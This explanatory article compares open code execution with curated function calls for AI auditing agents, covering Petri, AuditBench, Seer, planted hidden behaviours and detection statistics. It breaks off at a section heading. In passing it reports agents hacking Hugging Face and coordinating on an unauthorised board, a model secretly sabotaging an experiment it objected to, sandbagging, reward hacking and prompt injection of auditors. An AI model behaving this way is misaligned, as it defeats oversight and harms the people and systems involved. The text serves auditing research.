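# Open Code Execution or Curated Tools: How Tool Access Changes What AI Auditing Agents Find

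## What auditing agents are and what their tools let them do

An auditing agent, or auditor, is a language-model agent that investigates another AI model, called the target model, and reports what it finds. The auditor usually looks for a hidden behaviour, which is a tendency the target does not disclose when asked. Examples include flattering users and favouring one country's interests in policy discussions.

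AI developers build auditing agents partly because human auditors are slow and scarce. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic says it developed three such agents partly because a careful audit by hand takes a lot of researcher time and every new model adds to the work.

Some auditing agents can act only through curated function calls, which limit them to a fixed list of functions that people wrote in advance, such as sending the target a message or fetching a transcript. Others have open code execution and can write and run any program, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and machines a program can reach. Programmatic tool calling is between the two. The agent writes code that calls prepared functions instead of requesting them one at a time.

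### The working loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a program, often called a scaffold or harness, that carries out the model's requests and returns the results to it as text. In an audit, the agent reads its instructions and chooses an action, then uses the result to revise its hypothesis about the target and choose the next action. It continues until it runs out of budget or decides to stop, and then reports its findings.

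Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a fairly simple agent of this kind in *AuditBench*, a benchmark of models with planted behaviours. The agent keeps a research log and a folder of candidate behaviours. For each candidate, it records the suspected trigger, quotations from the target, and similar prompts that did not produce the behaviour. Once it has written 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), it must narrow its candidates to ten final predictions.

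An auditing agent learns about its specific target only from the results of its actions. If its only tool sends chat messages, it has to infer everything about the target from the replies, however well it reasons.

### The auditing game

When an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody knows whether there was nothing to find or the auditor missed something. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and auditors try to find it without being told what it is.

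Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method with human auditors in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). A "red team" secretly trained a model to do whatever it expected would score well with reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, even where the scores were flawed. Four "blue teams" then received the model and a sample of its training data. According to Anthropic, the teams first investigated freely, and then the organisers showed them one of the 52 odd behaviours the model had learned and asked for its root cause. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

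Researchers can run an agent on the same game as often as they like because it starts afresh each time, whereas a person can play only once before knowing the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agents 16 times on each target with each set of tools. Repeated runs give a detection rate, the share of runs that correctly identify the planted behaviour. A tool's value is the detection rate with it minus the rate without it.

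Another language model, called a judge model, usually scores the transcripts or decides whether an auditor's answer is right. Results depend a good deal on the scoring rule. In AuditBench, for example, a run succeeds if any of the agent's ten predictions matches the planted behaviour, so an agent with one right answer and nine wrong ones scores the same as an agent that names only the right one.

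An audit is also trivial if the target model readily discloses its hidden behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues first planted behaviours by training models on documents that described them, the models disclosed the behaviours on about 51% of test prompts. They then trained the models not to disclose them, and the more effective of two training methods cut the rate to about 2%.

Planted behaviours are limited as test material because researchers put them there, usually through narrow fine-tuning, a short burst of extra training on one theme. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an evaluation of interpretability tools, reports that results can vary significantly with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours also helps them find behaviours that arise naturally. A detection rate is therefore good evidence about which tools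 help in the auditing game, but weaker evidence about audits of real models.

### Petri, a curated design

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is the standard example of an auditor that works through curated functions. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluation software. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

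An auditor model runs the scenario, a target model responds, and a judge model scores the finished transcript. Each audit starts from a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of what to test. The running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* is a seed instruction to play a user near the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support the user's destructive plans. The auditor writes the target's system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and an opening message from the imaginary user. It then hands control to the target, reads the reply, prepares the next message and hands over control again.

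Meridian Labs' *Auditor Tools* lists the nine standard functions the auditor uses to do all this. They let the auditor set the system message, send a user message, create or remove a tool for the target, supply the result of a tool call, and resume, roll back, restart or end the conversation. Rollback, the most unusual of these, returns the target to an earlier point with no trace of what came after, while the auditor keeps its full record of the abandoned branch. The auditor can therefore try several approaches on a target in exactly the same state.

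At the end, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and justifies the scores in writing, citing particular messages. Some dimensions cover the audit itself. For instance, a score for auditor failure helps researchers avoid mistaking a botched scenario for a well-behaved target.

The auditor and the target have separate sets of tools. The auditor's nine functions act on the conversation, while the target's tools are only names and descriptions. If the target calls a tool to look up a bank balance, the auditor makes up a balance and sends it back. A Petri target can therefore appear to delete files or run programs when no code runs, and giving the target a simulated terminal does not let the auditor execute code.

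Researchers can extend the auditor's list with custom functions that run real code. One of Meridian Labs' examples lets the auditor send any query to a real database. This function is still curated, since a person wrote it and chose to include it, but accepting any query brings it closer to open execution.

### Three meanings of "more tools"

When people say that an auditor has "more tools", they may mean any of three things.

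Tool access can vary in three ways. The first is the form of an action. The auditor can make a structured request, naming a function and filling in its arguments, or it can write code. The second is the set of operations the auditor can carry out, by whatever route. The third is evidence access, or what the auditor may look at. With black-box access it sees only the target's replies, while white-box access also lets it examine the target's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or its activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). The auditor may also have access to training data, as the blue teams did.

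Seer, a software library for running agents that investigate models, lets users separately set what code the agent can run, how it receives its tools, and how it accesses the target model. According to *Seer Documentation*, a full sandbox lets the agent run arbitrary code, while a scoped sandbox lets it call only the functions that the researcher exposes. The researcher can offer those functions as structured tools or as a code library. The agent can access the target through an online interface or on a machine that the agent controls.

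| What changes | Before | After | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of action | Auditor requests a message-sending function, one call at a time | Auditor writes code that calls the same function | Operations on the target; replies only |
| Operations | Auditor's code can call only that function | Auditor's code can do anything the sandbox permits | Code as the form; replies only |
| Evidence access | Target sits behind an online interface | Target's weights sit in the sandbox | Code as the form; any program |

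The separation is imperfect, because code brings loops and arithmetic, so a change of form adds a little to what the auditor can do with its results. But open execution and white-box access are different things, though they are often treated as the same. In one of Seer's examples, an agent with a full code notebook investigates the Chinese model Kimi purely through its replies. Sheshadri and colleagues instructed their agent not to write code, yet in some runs gave it a function that returned readable features extracted from the target's activations.

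The three often change together. If a researcher moves an auditor from a chat function to a notebook with the target's weights loaded and the detection rate rises, nobody can tell which of the three changes was responsible.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in an experiment with Petri, reported in *Audit tools of the trade*. They gave auditors functions for reading the target's past transcripts on a related benchmark. Scores for reward hacking, here meaning that a coding agent makes a project's checks report success without doing the work, rose for all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. But the auditors had also received the benchmark's abstract, to explain what the transcripts were. When the researchers supplied the abstract alone, most of the effect remained, so the increase came mostly from better instructions rather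 than from the extra evidence.

### One question through both arrangements

Suppose that researchers want to know whether a target flatters users more when they claim expertise.

With Petri, researchers write the question into a seed. The auditor gives the target an ordinary system message, sends it a weak short story and asks for an opinion. The target replies that the story has promise but drags in the middle. The auditor rolls the conversation back and sends the same story with one added sentence, in which the user claims to teach creative writing at a university. Now the target praises the pacing. One such pair proves little because a model's replies vary, so the auditor repeats the comparison with a business plan, a poem and a proof. The default limit in Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* is 30 turns, and each pair needs two replies, so an audit can fit at most 15 pairs.

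The auditor then ends the conversation, and the judge scores the transcript as a whole for sycophancy. To score the difference between experts and everyone else, the researchers would have to write a new judging dimension. They can also run the same seed many times to collect more pairs, but the auditor can't request those runs itself with its standard functions.

With open code execution, the auditor starts by writing a program. The program takes 400 pieces of mediocre writing, makes two versions of a request for each, one with a claim of expertise and one without, and sends all 800 requests to the target. It passes the replies to a judge model, which rates each for flattery from 1 to 10. The program then computes the difference between the two ratings for each piece of writing and averages the differences over all $n = 400$ pieces. The standard error of that average, roughly how far it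 is likely to be off by chance, is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

If $s$ is 2 points, for example, the standard error is about 0.5 with fifteen pairs and 0.1 with 400. A true difference of half a point would be hard to distinguish from noise in the Petri run but clear with 400 pairs. The auditor can then write a second program to check whether the flattery depends on the claimed expertise matching the subject. If it also has the target's weights, it can compare the activations that the two versions produce. These results all depend on programs that no person checked beforehand, and the auditor may read only a handful of the 800 replies.

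Not all of this requires open execution. Programmatic tool calling would be enough to collect the 400 pairs, since the auditor would only have to call a message-sending function in a loop. A scaffolded tool could also collect them. This is a function that does part of the work itself, for example by having a second model write many varied prompts. A developer could write one that takes two descriptions of a user and returns 400 scored pairs, but would have to anticipate the question, or at least the type of question. The auditor also might not use the tool well. Sheshadri and colleagues report a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool that yields good evidence on its own may not help an agent that has access to it.

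Supporters of open code execution argue that a fixed set of functions limits what an auditor can find, because nobody can list in advance every operation an investigation will need. Supporters of curated function calls argue that auditors find more, with fewer mistakes and less danger, when people have designed and tested the operations beforehand.

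## The case for open code execution

If a hidden behaviour shows up only under an operation that nobody thought to include in the auditor's list of functions, the auditor will miss it, and more runs won't help. Suppose that each run has probability $q$ of revealing the behaviour. The probability that at least one of $k$ independent runs reveals it is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is small but above zero, this approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. If no sequence of the available functions can reveal the behaviour, $q$ is zero and this stays at zero for every $k$. A thousand clean runs then look the same whether or not the target is harmless. An auditor that can write programs can build the missing operation once it identifies the need for one.

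A recent case shows the kind of behaviour that a fixed list of tools may not be able to test. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. They coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a standard Petri audit, the auditor deals with one target and makes up everything else the target sees. It could write the other agents' posts, but it would then learn only how the target responds to an invented conspirator, not what twenty copies of the target do when they can write to each other. With code execution and a connection to the target, an auditor could start the twenty copies, give them a shared file and read what they write. A researcher could also add a function for this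 to the fixed list, but probably would not think of it until after such an incident.

For ordinary conversations, the argument is weaker than it sounds. Petri's message function accepts any text, so the auditor can in principle ask the target anything. The turn limit prevents it from running an experiment with 800 replies, but a developer can raise that limit. Few operations would remain out of reach with unlimited turns, and several of those, such as retraining the target or reading its activations, depend more on access to evidence than on code.

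### New categories of misbehaviour

A 2026 proposal for an open-ended alignment auditor, posted on the funding site Manifund, makes the related complaint that tools like Petri "don't find novel categories of issues themselves" and mostly help people dig into scenarios that humans supply. The applicants describe current practice as whack-a-mole, in which developers notice a bad behaviour, write tests for it, train the model until it passes and then discover the next one. They argue that developers write too few scenarios because inventing them takes so much labour and creativity. They cite training methods from Anthropic that worked on its own tests of harmful behaviour by agents but failed in fairly similar scenarios that researchers found a few months later.

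Petri's developers describe its purpose similarly. Anthropic introduced it as a tool for researchers to explore hypotheses about model behaviour, and Meridian Labs supplies more than 170 ready-made seeds. Anthropic also audited Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in an April 2026 system card (a developer's published safety report). *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary, reports that people wrote about 1,150 scenario descriptions for that audit, and the auditor ran 2,300 sessions from them.

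But this complaint is about who chooses the question, which code execution does not settle. An auditor given a seed about flattery will study flattery even if it has a full programming environment, while one told to look for anything worrying can choose what to investigate, even with only nine functions.

The applicants' remedy is to use far more computing power on each scenario, so that the agent can build elaborate environments that the target doesn't recognise as tests. They want the finished agent to recreate the Hugging Face incident from only a high-level description. An agent would probably need to write code to do that, so the proposal leans towards open execution without arguing for it. The agent is only a plan. The applicants asked for funding to test its feasibility in August, and they did not expect to finish it in that time.

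Sheahan (2026) shares this worry but chooses a different remedy. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an OpenAI post, Sheahan argues that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Sheahan has reasoning models search real conversations for user responses that suggest the model did something wrong. This gives the auditor new evidence, whatever kind of tools it has.

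### What an auditor can do with code

Suppose an auditor suspects that a target writes worse software for one company. If the auditor can execute code, it can run a paired comparison like the one for flattery, asking the target to do each of 300 programming tasks twice, once for that company and once for an invented company as a control. It can then write a program that runs the target's code against tests and counts the failures. An auditor that could only read the code, or ask a judge model to rate it, might miss a subtle bug that running the code would expose.

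Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, makes the most direct case for this approach. Its *You and Your Research Agent* describes its "single biggest lesson" as giving research agents "direct, interactive, stateful access to a notebook". A notebook runs code in small pieces and keeps the results in memory, so an agent can load a large model once and then try one idea after another. If a step fails, the agent reruns only that step, whereas an agent working with scripts has to load everything again. Goodfire also argues that the most ambitious research questions "cannot be reduced to a checklist of steps", because researchers want an agent to follow surprising leads.

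In one trial, Goodfire gave its agent Scribe a model of DNA, a tool that splits the model's activations into more readable features, and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. It told Scribe only to find interesting features related to known biology. Scribe found a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA, even though nobody had written a function for finding features of that kind. Human researchers had already reported the same feature in the paper that introduced the DNA model.

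Goodfire's evidence is informal and comes from a neighbouring field. Goodfire gives no success rates, and it compares notebooks with scripts, both of which allow any code. It also found that its agents described negative results too favourably and sometimes mistook bugs for breakthroughs.

Arya Jakkli and four other contributors built Seer partly on Goodfire's work, according to the project's Manifund page. One Seer tutorial sets up an audit with open code execution. The target is a version of Google's Gemma 2 that researchers trained to have a secret preference for thinking its user is female. The auditor gets a notebook on a rented graphics processor, with the target loaded and a library of interpretability tools to import. It sees the target only as "model_0", because the model's real name ends in "user-female", which would give away the answer.

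An auditor with open code execution can import prepared tools, so it need not lose any curated function. Supporters can argue that an auditor with both can do everything a curated auditor can and more, though it may not use the extra freedom well.

### A behaviour on one prompt in 500

Much of the practical case for code is that it lets an auditor send more prompts. Suppose a target misbehaves on 1 in 500 of the prompts an auditor might send, and the auditor picks its prompts independently. Each prompt then misses the behaviour with probability 0.998, so the chance that $n$ prompts catch it at least once is $1-0.998^n$.

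An auditor that sends 60 single prompts has a chance of

$$1-0.998^{60}\approx 0.11$$

or about 11%. A script that sends 2,000 has a chance of about 98%, and on average it will see the behaviour four times. As a rule of thumb, an auditor needs about $3/p$ prompts for a 95% chance of catching a behaviour with rate $p$. That is 1,500 prompts here, and 30,000 for a behaviour that appears once in 10,000.

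However, a curated function that sends 40 prompts per call reaches the same 98% in 50 calls. The auditor writes no code, and a person has already checked the function. The gain may therefore come from sending more prompts rather than from writing code. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that its agent did best with scaffolded tools that generate varied prompts for the target, which fits this explanation.

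The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour when it appears. Nobody will read 2,000 replies closely, and a judge model that wrongly flags 1% of them would add about 20 false alarms to the four real cases.

Choosing prompts well can matter more than sending many. Suppose the behaviour is rare overall because it appears only in replies to questions about tax, and only in one in five of those. Ten tax questions have about an 89% chance of revealing it, so an auditor that guesses the right subject does nearly as well as the script with a tiny fraction of the prompts. If the script's prompts never mention tax, none of the 2,000 will reveal it. The same is true of a bulk function whose author chose the subjects and left out tax.

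The freedom to write code matters more after the auditor finds its first bad replies. Suppose all four came from prompts that mention a date after 2027. With code, the auditor can take 1,000 ordinary prompts, change only the date in each and compare the replies. It can't do this with a function that generates its own varied prompts, because it can't keep the rest of each prompt the same. It could use a more general function that accepts any list of prompts, but it would have to write out all 2,000 versions. At 50 tokens each, that is 100,000 tokens instead of a few lines of code. A developer could add a function for editing prompts, but only after foreseeing the experiment.

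### The argument against black-box audits

Supporters of broader tools can also draw on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). It points out that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, can never show that none does. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that outside auditors have to choose among them by rules of thumb, so they can miss backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Auditors who can only query a model also can't study it separately from the filters around it.

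Auditors with the weights can also use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can fine-tune the model to see whether harmful abilities return. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

One of their examples is a model that may pander to users' political views. A black-box auditor can only collect replies and report that none of them pander. An auditor with white-box access can train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. That is stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of harmless replies. However, a capable model will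 usually represent something the user has just told it, so the test may seldom rule out pandering in such a model.

All of this is about access to evidence rather than code, since a curated function can give an auditor the result of a gradient search without the auditor writing any code.

Casper and colleagues come closest to the question of code when they discuss security. They propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run arbitrary processes on a model through an interface that keeps them from copying its weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests on mock copies of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. They thought more customisable interfaces were needed, and described building one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure as an open problem. This gives some support to open execution, because a small, fixed set of white-box functions would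 not provide the flexibility they wanted.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, and the replies show how it behaves. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper does not settle when auditors need stronger access.

### Auditors that already run code

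Public accounts of auditors that run code freely are scarce. The clearest example is one of the three agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. This evaluation agent receives a description of a behaviour and designs a test to distinguish a model that has the behaviour from one that does not. According to reading group notes by Boyer (2025), the agent's tools were a connection to the target model and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which it used to carry out its plan. The evaluation agent distinguished the models in 88% of runs.

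Since a person had already described the behaviour, the 88% measures how well the agent builds a test, and is little evidence of whether it would discover something nobody had described. Most of the failures were on a few subtle or rare behaviours, where bulk sampling should help most, so code access alone did not solve the problem.

In its larger audits, Anthropic has given the auditor better environments and more evidence. The investigator that audited Claude Mythos Preview still had a fixed list of actions, such as simulating users and rewinding conversations. Anthropic added real sandboxed computers, some with copies of its internal code. *Automated Behavioral Audit* lists them among the investigator's capabilities, but they replaced simulated tools, so they probably gave the target a real machine to work on rather than letting the investigator program freely. *Anthropic should measure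 the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in audits of the later Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, which changes the evidence available to the auditor.

Investigators are also turning to automation because of the volume of material. Three people spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident for METR. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from their message board. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the team used AI to analyse this material, at a cost of roughly $400,000. An agent that fetched one fragment per call would need 1.2 million calls to see the whole message board. Open code execution would solve that problem, but so would a prepared function that divided the files among many readers,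 as long as its author knew what the readers should look for.

Open code execution may become more useful relative to curated tools as agents improve. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes that auditing researchers build tools that raise agents' scores on standard tests. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt warned that a tool might greatly help today's agents by saving them effort or helping them notice something, while a human could do almost as well without it by trying harder. If so, stronger agents will have less need of prepared tools.

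## The case for curated function calls

Prepared tools could still be worth having even if auditors became good enough to write their own. A developer can test a function before any audit depends on it and run it unchanged on every model. The function can also shorten a huge output so that an agent can read it. A short list of functions also limits the harm an auditor can do by mistake or under someone else's influence.

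### Testing a function once

An auditor that writes its own experiments writes new code each time, and any of it may be wrong. If each script has a 2% chance of containing a bug that changes the result, and an audit uses 40 scripts, the chance that at least one has such a bug is $1-0.98^{40}\approx 0.55$. A developer can spend a week testing a prepared function, and every later audit that uses it benefits from the testing.

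Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes such testing. Developers write realistic tasks with checkable answers, let an agent attempt them with the tools, and read the transcripts to see where it went wrong. They hold back some tasks to check that the improvements carry over. For example, Anthropic noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse. The code worked, so testing it alone would have missed the problem. Anthropic rewrote the tool's description to stop this.

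The worst bugs in an audit produce a plausible result instead of an error message. Suppose an auditor with open code execution runs the flattery comparison on a target whose weights it holds. A chat model expects its input in a chat template, a format with special markers that show where each message begins and ends. Online interfaces usually add these markers automatically, but a program that runs the model directly has to add them itself. The auditor's script applies the template to the requests that claim expertise, but the auditor forgets to apply it in the separate part of the script that handles the requests without that claim.

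Without the markers, the target may not treat the text as a request at all. It may simply continue it, perhaps by adding a paragraph to the user's message, and the judge model finds little flattery in that. Suppose the true average flattery scores are these:

| | Template applied | Template missing |
|---|---|---|
| User claims expertise | 6 | 3 |
| User makes no claim | 6 | 3 |

This target flatters everyone equally, but the script compares the top left cell with the bottom right one and reports a difference of 3 points. With 400 pairs and a standard error of 0.1, the difference is 30 standard errors from zero, and sending more prompts would make the false finding look more certain.

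*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines flaws in a sycophancy benchmark, defines a "template confound" as a feature of a prompt template that changes along with the variable under study but isn't part of it. Its examples concern the wording and layout of prompts, but the definition fits here too. The reported number mixes the two effects, and reanalyzing the same data can't separate them. Researchers have to run the missing combinations, which are the other two cells of the table.

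The same mistake would spoil a comparison of activations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat-trained version and found that 40% of the features specific to the chat version respond mainly to template markers. If a script left the markers out of one condition, many features would be missing there, and the auditor might attribute their absence to the user's claim of expertise.

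A prepared comparison function can prevent this by accepting two lists of messages rather than finished text and applying the template to both with the same code. Before releasing the function, the developer gives it identical messages for both conditions and checks that the average difference is close to zero. The faulty script would have failed that check by 3 points. An auditor could run the same check on its own scripts, but it might not do so every time.

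If a curated function has a bug, every audit that uses it will be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will look like confirmation. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compared 612 results on alignment benchmarks before and after bug fixes in its shared evaluation code. One bug cut off the ends of long prompts, and another made the code check only the start of each reply for the answer. The average for each model and each prompt format moved by less than 0.04 points, but individual results moved by up to 0.51. One of the three models was much more sensitive to the fixes than the other two, so the bugs had also distorted the comparison between models.

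Users also cannot assume that someone has tested a published function. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checked whether tools in four agent benchmarks behave as advertised. In MedAgentBench, which uses clinical records, the tool meant to write to a record does not change anything.

A fault shared across many audits is at least easier to find than a bug in a script that an auditor wrote for one audit, because the shared fault recurs. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of their own audits for behaviour they had not planted. In about a fifth, they found targets writing the user's next message into their own replies. They traced this to training data for one of their methods, in which 11.2% of the examples on average had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment.

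### Comparing one model with another

Companies and regulators often want to know whether a model behaves worse than another model or its own predecessor. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran every target on the same 181 seeds, and three judge models scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds give the target an opportunity to misbehave, and that number is largely arbitrary. A deception score of 0.2 means little alone, but it means more if another model scored 0.05 on the same seeds. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs partly so that people across the industry would regard its results as neutral.

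Results are much harder to compare when researchers adapt the test to the target. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote and revised scenarios to find serious failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that its team is about to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while eleven other models did so once in 220 runs combined. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because they developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might fail as often in a version developed against it. An auditor that writes a new experiment for each target would create the same problem.

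However, fixed scenarios matter more for comparability than a fixed list of functions. Lynch and colleagues ran their scenarios in Petri, so a fixed list of functions didn't make their results comparable. An auditor with code execution can also save its program and run it unchanged on every model. That would hold the test more constant than Petri does, since a Petri auditor improvises its messages. Comparability is therefore only a weak reason to forbid code, though it is a good reason to fix the experiment before comparing models.

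### From activations to a readable list

The best reason to prepare interpretability tools is to filter the raw data, which is far too large for an agent to read. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter their data in several stages. One of their tools uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a plain-language label, such as "AI governance and oversight".

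The tool runs the target on 50 fixed prompts, one of which asks the target what it is optimising for that users don't know about. The tool records the activations at layer 50, where the target represents each token with 8,192 numbers. If the prompts average 40 tokens, the tool records about 16 million numbers in total.

The autoencoder converts these into features, and the tool keeps the 50 strongest at each token. That still leaves 100,000 labels, or about a million tokens if each label takes ten. By comparison, Claude Code limits a tool response to 25,000 tokens by default. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, then removes features whose labels concern punctuation, formatting and other low-level matters. In another pass, it scores each token position from 0 to 1 for how well the remaining features fit a specific common theme. The tool discards positions that score below 0.4 and gives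 the auditor the rest.

The list can be useful, although a real finding could be lost at any step. For one target trained to oppose AI regulation, the list included features about regulation and criticism of governments, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the tool, compared with 1 of 16 without it.

The function takes no arguments, so the auditor can't choose the prompts. A target that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers may compute nothing unusual on prompts that never mention Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find that behaviour. The dictionary also comes from the original Llama model, so it may have no entry for something the target learned in later training.

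Keeping only the 50 strongest features removes any feature that ranks 51st at every token, even if it is never active in an ordinary model. An auditor can also miss a contrast between two kinds of prompt by seeing the feature list for only one of them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models trained to deliberately underperform on evaluations, and found a refusal feature that was among the strongest on evaluations but not on ordinary requests. Even so, the researchers remained divided on whether sparse autoencoders would have helped their auditors.

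In the first pass, Haiku must exclude a feature when in doubt. The listed exclusions include code syntax, features about testing, and date fields. If a target misbehaves only when a prompt mentions a date after 2027, the date features may be the only clue. In the second pass, Haiku rejects features about the model's identity and the assistant's style of communication. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, since every prompt includes the target model's identity. But two of the planted behaviours are self-promotion and growing steadily more peppy, and the features most relevant to them could easily fall into the rejected categories.

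Haiku also receives only the labels, which usually describe the text that activates a feature rather than what the feature does to the output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the two differ for 70.7% of the features they could interpret reliably on both the input and output sides. A feature with a dull label may therefore have an important effect.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose the 0.4 cut-off by trying values from 0 to 1 on 12 targets whose behaviours they knew. A lower cut-off let in too much noise, and a higher one removed too many positions. One of those targets was the model that opposes AI regulation, so the tool's clearest success came on a model its developers had used to tune it. They could not tune a filter this way for a behaviour nobody has discovered.

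An auditor with a notebook could keep the raw activations in memory, print only the features it wanted, and go back for others if its first idea failed. It would have to invent and test its own filter, though, and might use many more tokens. Liu and colleagues report that their purpose-built agent for interpreting features was substantially more token-efficient than a general-purpose coding agent. But a readable summary may add little to what the auditor already has. In *Would this change your answer?*, agents with activation-reading tools predicted the results of experiments on a model's behaviour no better than agents that only read the transcript.

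### Limiting a mistaken or manipulated auditor

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, advises developers in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs shell commands. If an agent needs to write a file, the developer should give it a function that only writes files. The guidance covers both agents that make mistakes and agents that follow malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

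An auditor spends much of its time reading text from a model that may be hostile. If the auditor followed an instruction in the target's reply, Petri's nine standard functions would let it ruin the transcript but not delete the researchers' files. A function's safety also depends on its permissions. OWASP recommends giving each tool only the access it needs, and a function that accepts any database query is much safer with a read-only account. A sandbox similarly limits what code can access.

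A narrow set of functions also gives developers one place to check what the auditor does. In Petri 2.0, a classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it, and returns it for rewriting if it seems unrealistic. The classifier and more realistic seeds together cut the rate at which Claude targets recognised that they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. A script that contacts the target directly could bypass such a check unless the developers built the check into the connection itself.

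### Shared blind spots

Audits that use the same tools can all miss the same behaviour. Suppose three audits each miss 30% of hidden behaviours. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given behaviour only 2.7% of the time ($0.3^3=0.027$). If they miss the same behaviours because they share functions and seeds, the figure stays at 30%, and three clean audits are no more reassuring than one. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues found that Petri's original seeds dealt largely with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which left out much of what AuditBench planted.

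Supporters of curation reply that developers can extend the list after each miss. Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds, including some about collusion between agents, and Anthropic invited outside researchers to contribute more. In another case, Anthropic used an agent to scan 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The agent missed one of the four incidents now known. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

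This reply works only if somebody learns of the miss. Researchers see every failure in an auditing game, but with a deployed model they may learn of one only after it has caused harm. Extending the list also has drawbacks. New seeds change the average scores, so researchers have to rerun older models for a fair comparison. Anthropic warns in its own advice on tools that too many of them can distract an agent. New seeds also don't give the auditor new operations. Developers who rely on curated functions therefore need some other way to discover what is missing, such as reports from users or an auditor with fewer restrictions.

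## Whether acting through code makes agents more accurate

The arguments for open code execution and for curated functions both depend partly on whether an agent does a task better when it acts by writing programs. Researchers have tested this on travel planning, function calling and software repair, though not on audits. The most useful experiments keep the model and task the same and change only how the agent acts.

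### Code against structured calls

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. Their method, CodeAct, has the agent write every action as Python code. They tested 17 language models on 82 tasks in areas such as finance and travel planning. Most tasks needed several functions, and each model called the same functions in three formats: Python, plain text in a fixed pattern, and JSON, the usual format for structured function calls.

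Code gave the best or joint best success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. Wang and colleagues report success rates up to 20 percentage points higher with code, and up to 30% fewer actions.

They attribute this mainly to code's ability to combine calls in a single action. A program can pass one function's output to another, or use a loop to apply the same steps to every item in a list. In a separate test that allowed only one call per action, most models did about as well with code as with the other formats, or somewhat better.

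Some of the gain may also come from the turn limit. Wang and colleagues limited each attempt to ten turns, and the GPT-4 model averaged 5.5 turns with code against 7.6 with JSON. A format that uses more turns will hit the limit more often, even if the agent's decisions are just as good. The same would be true of an auditor under Petri's default limit of 30 turns.

The weaker models gained much less. None of the eight open-source models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, and the best of them did slightly better with JSON than with code.

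### Purpose-built commands and the plain shell

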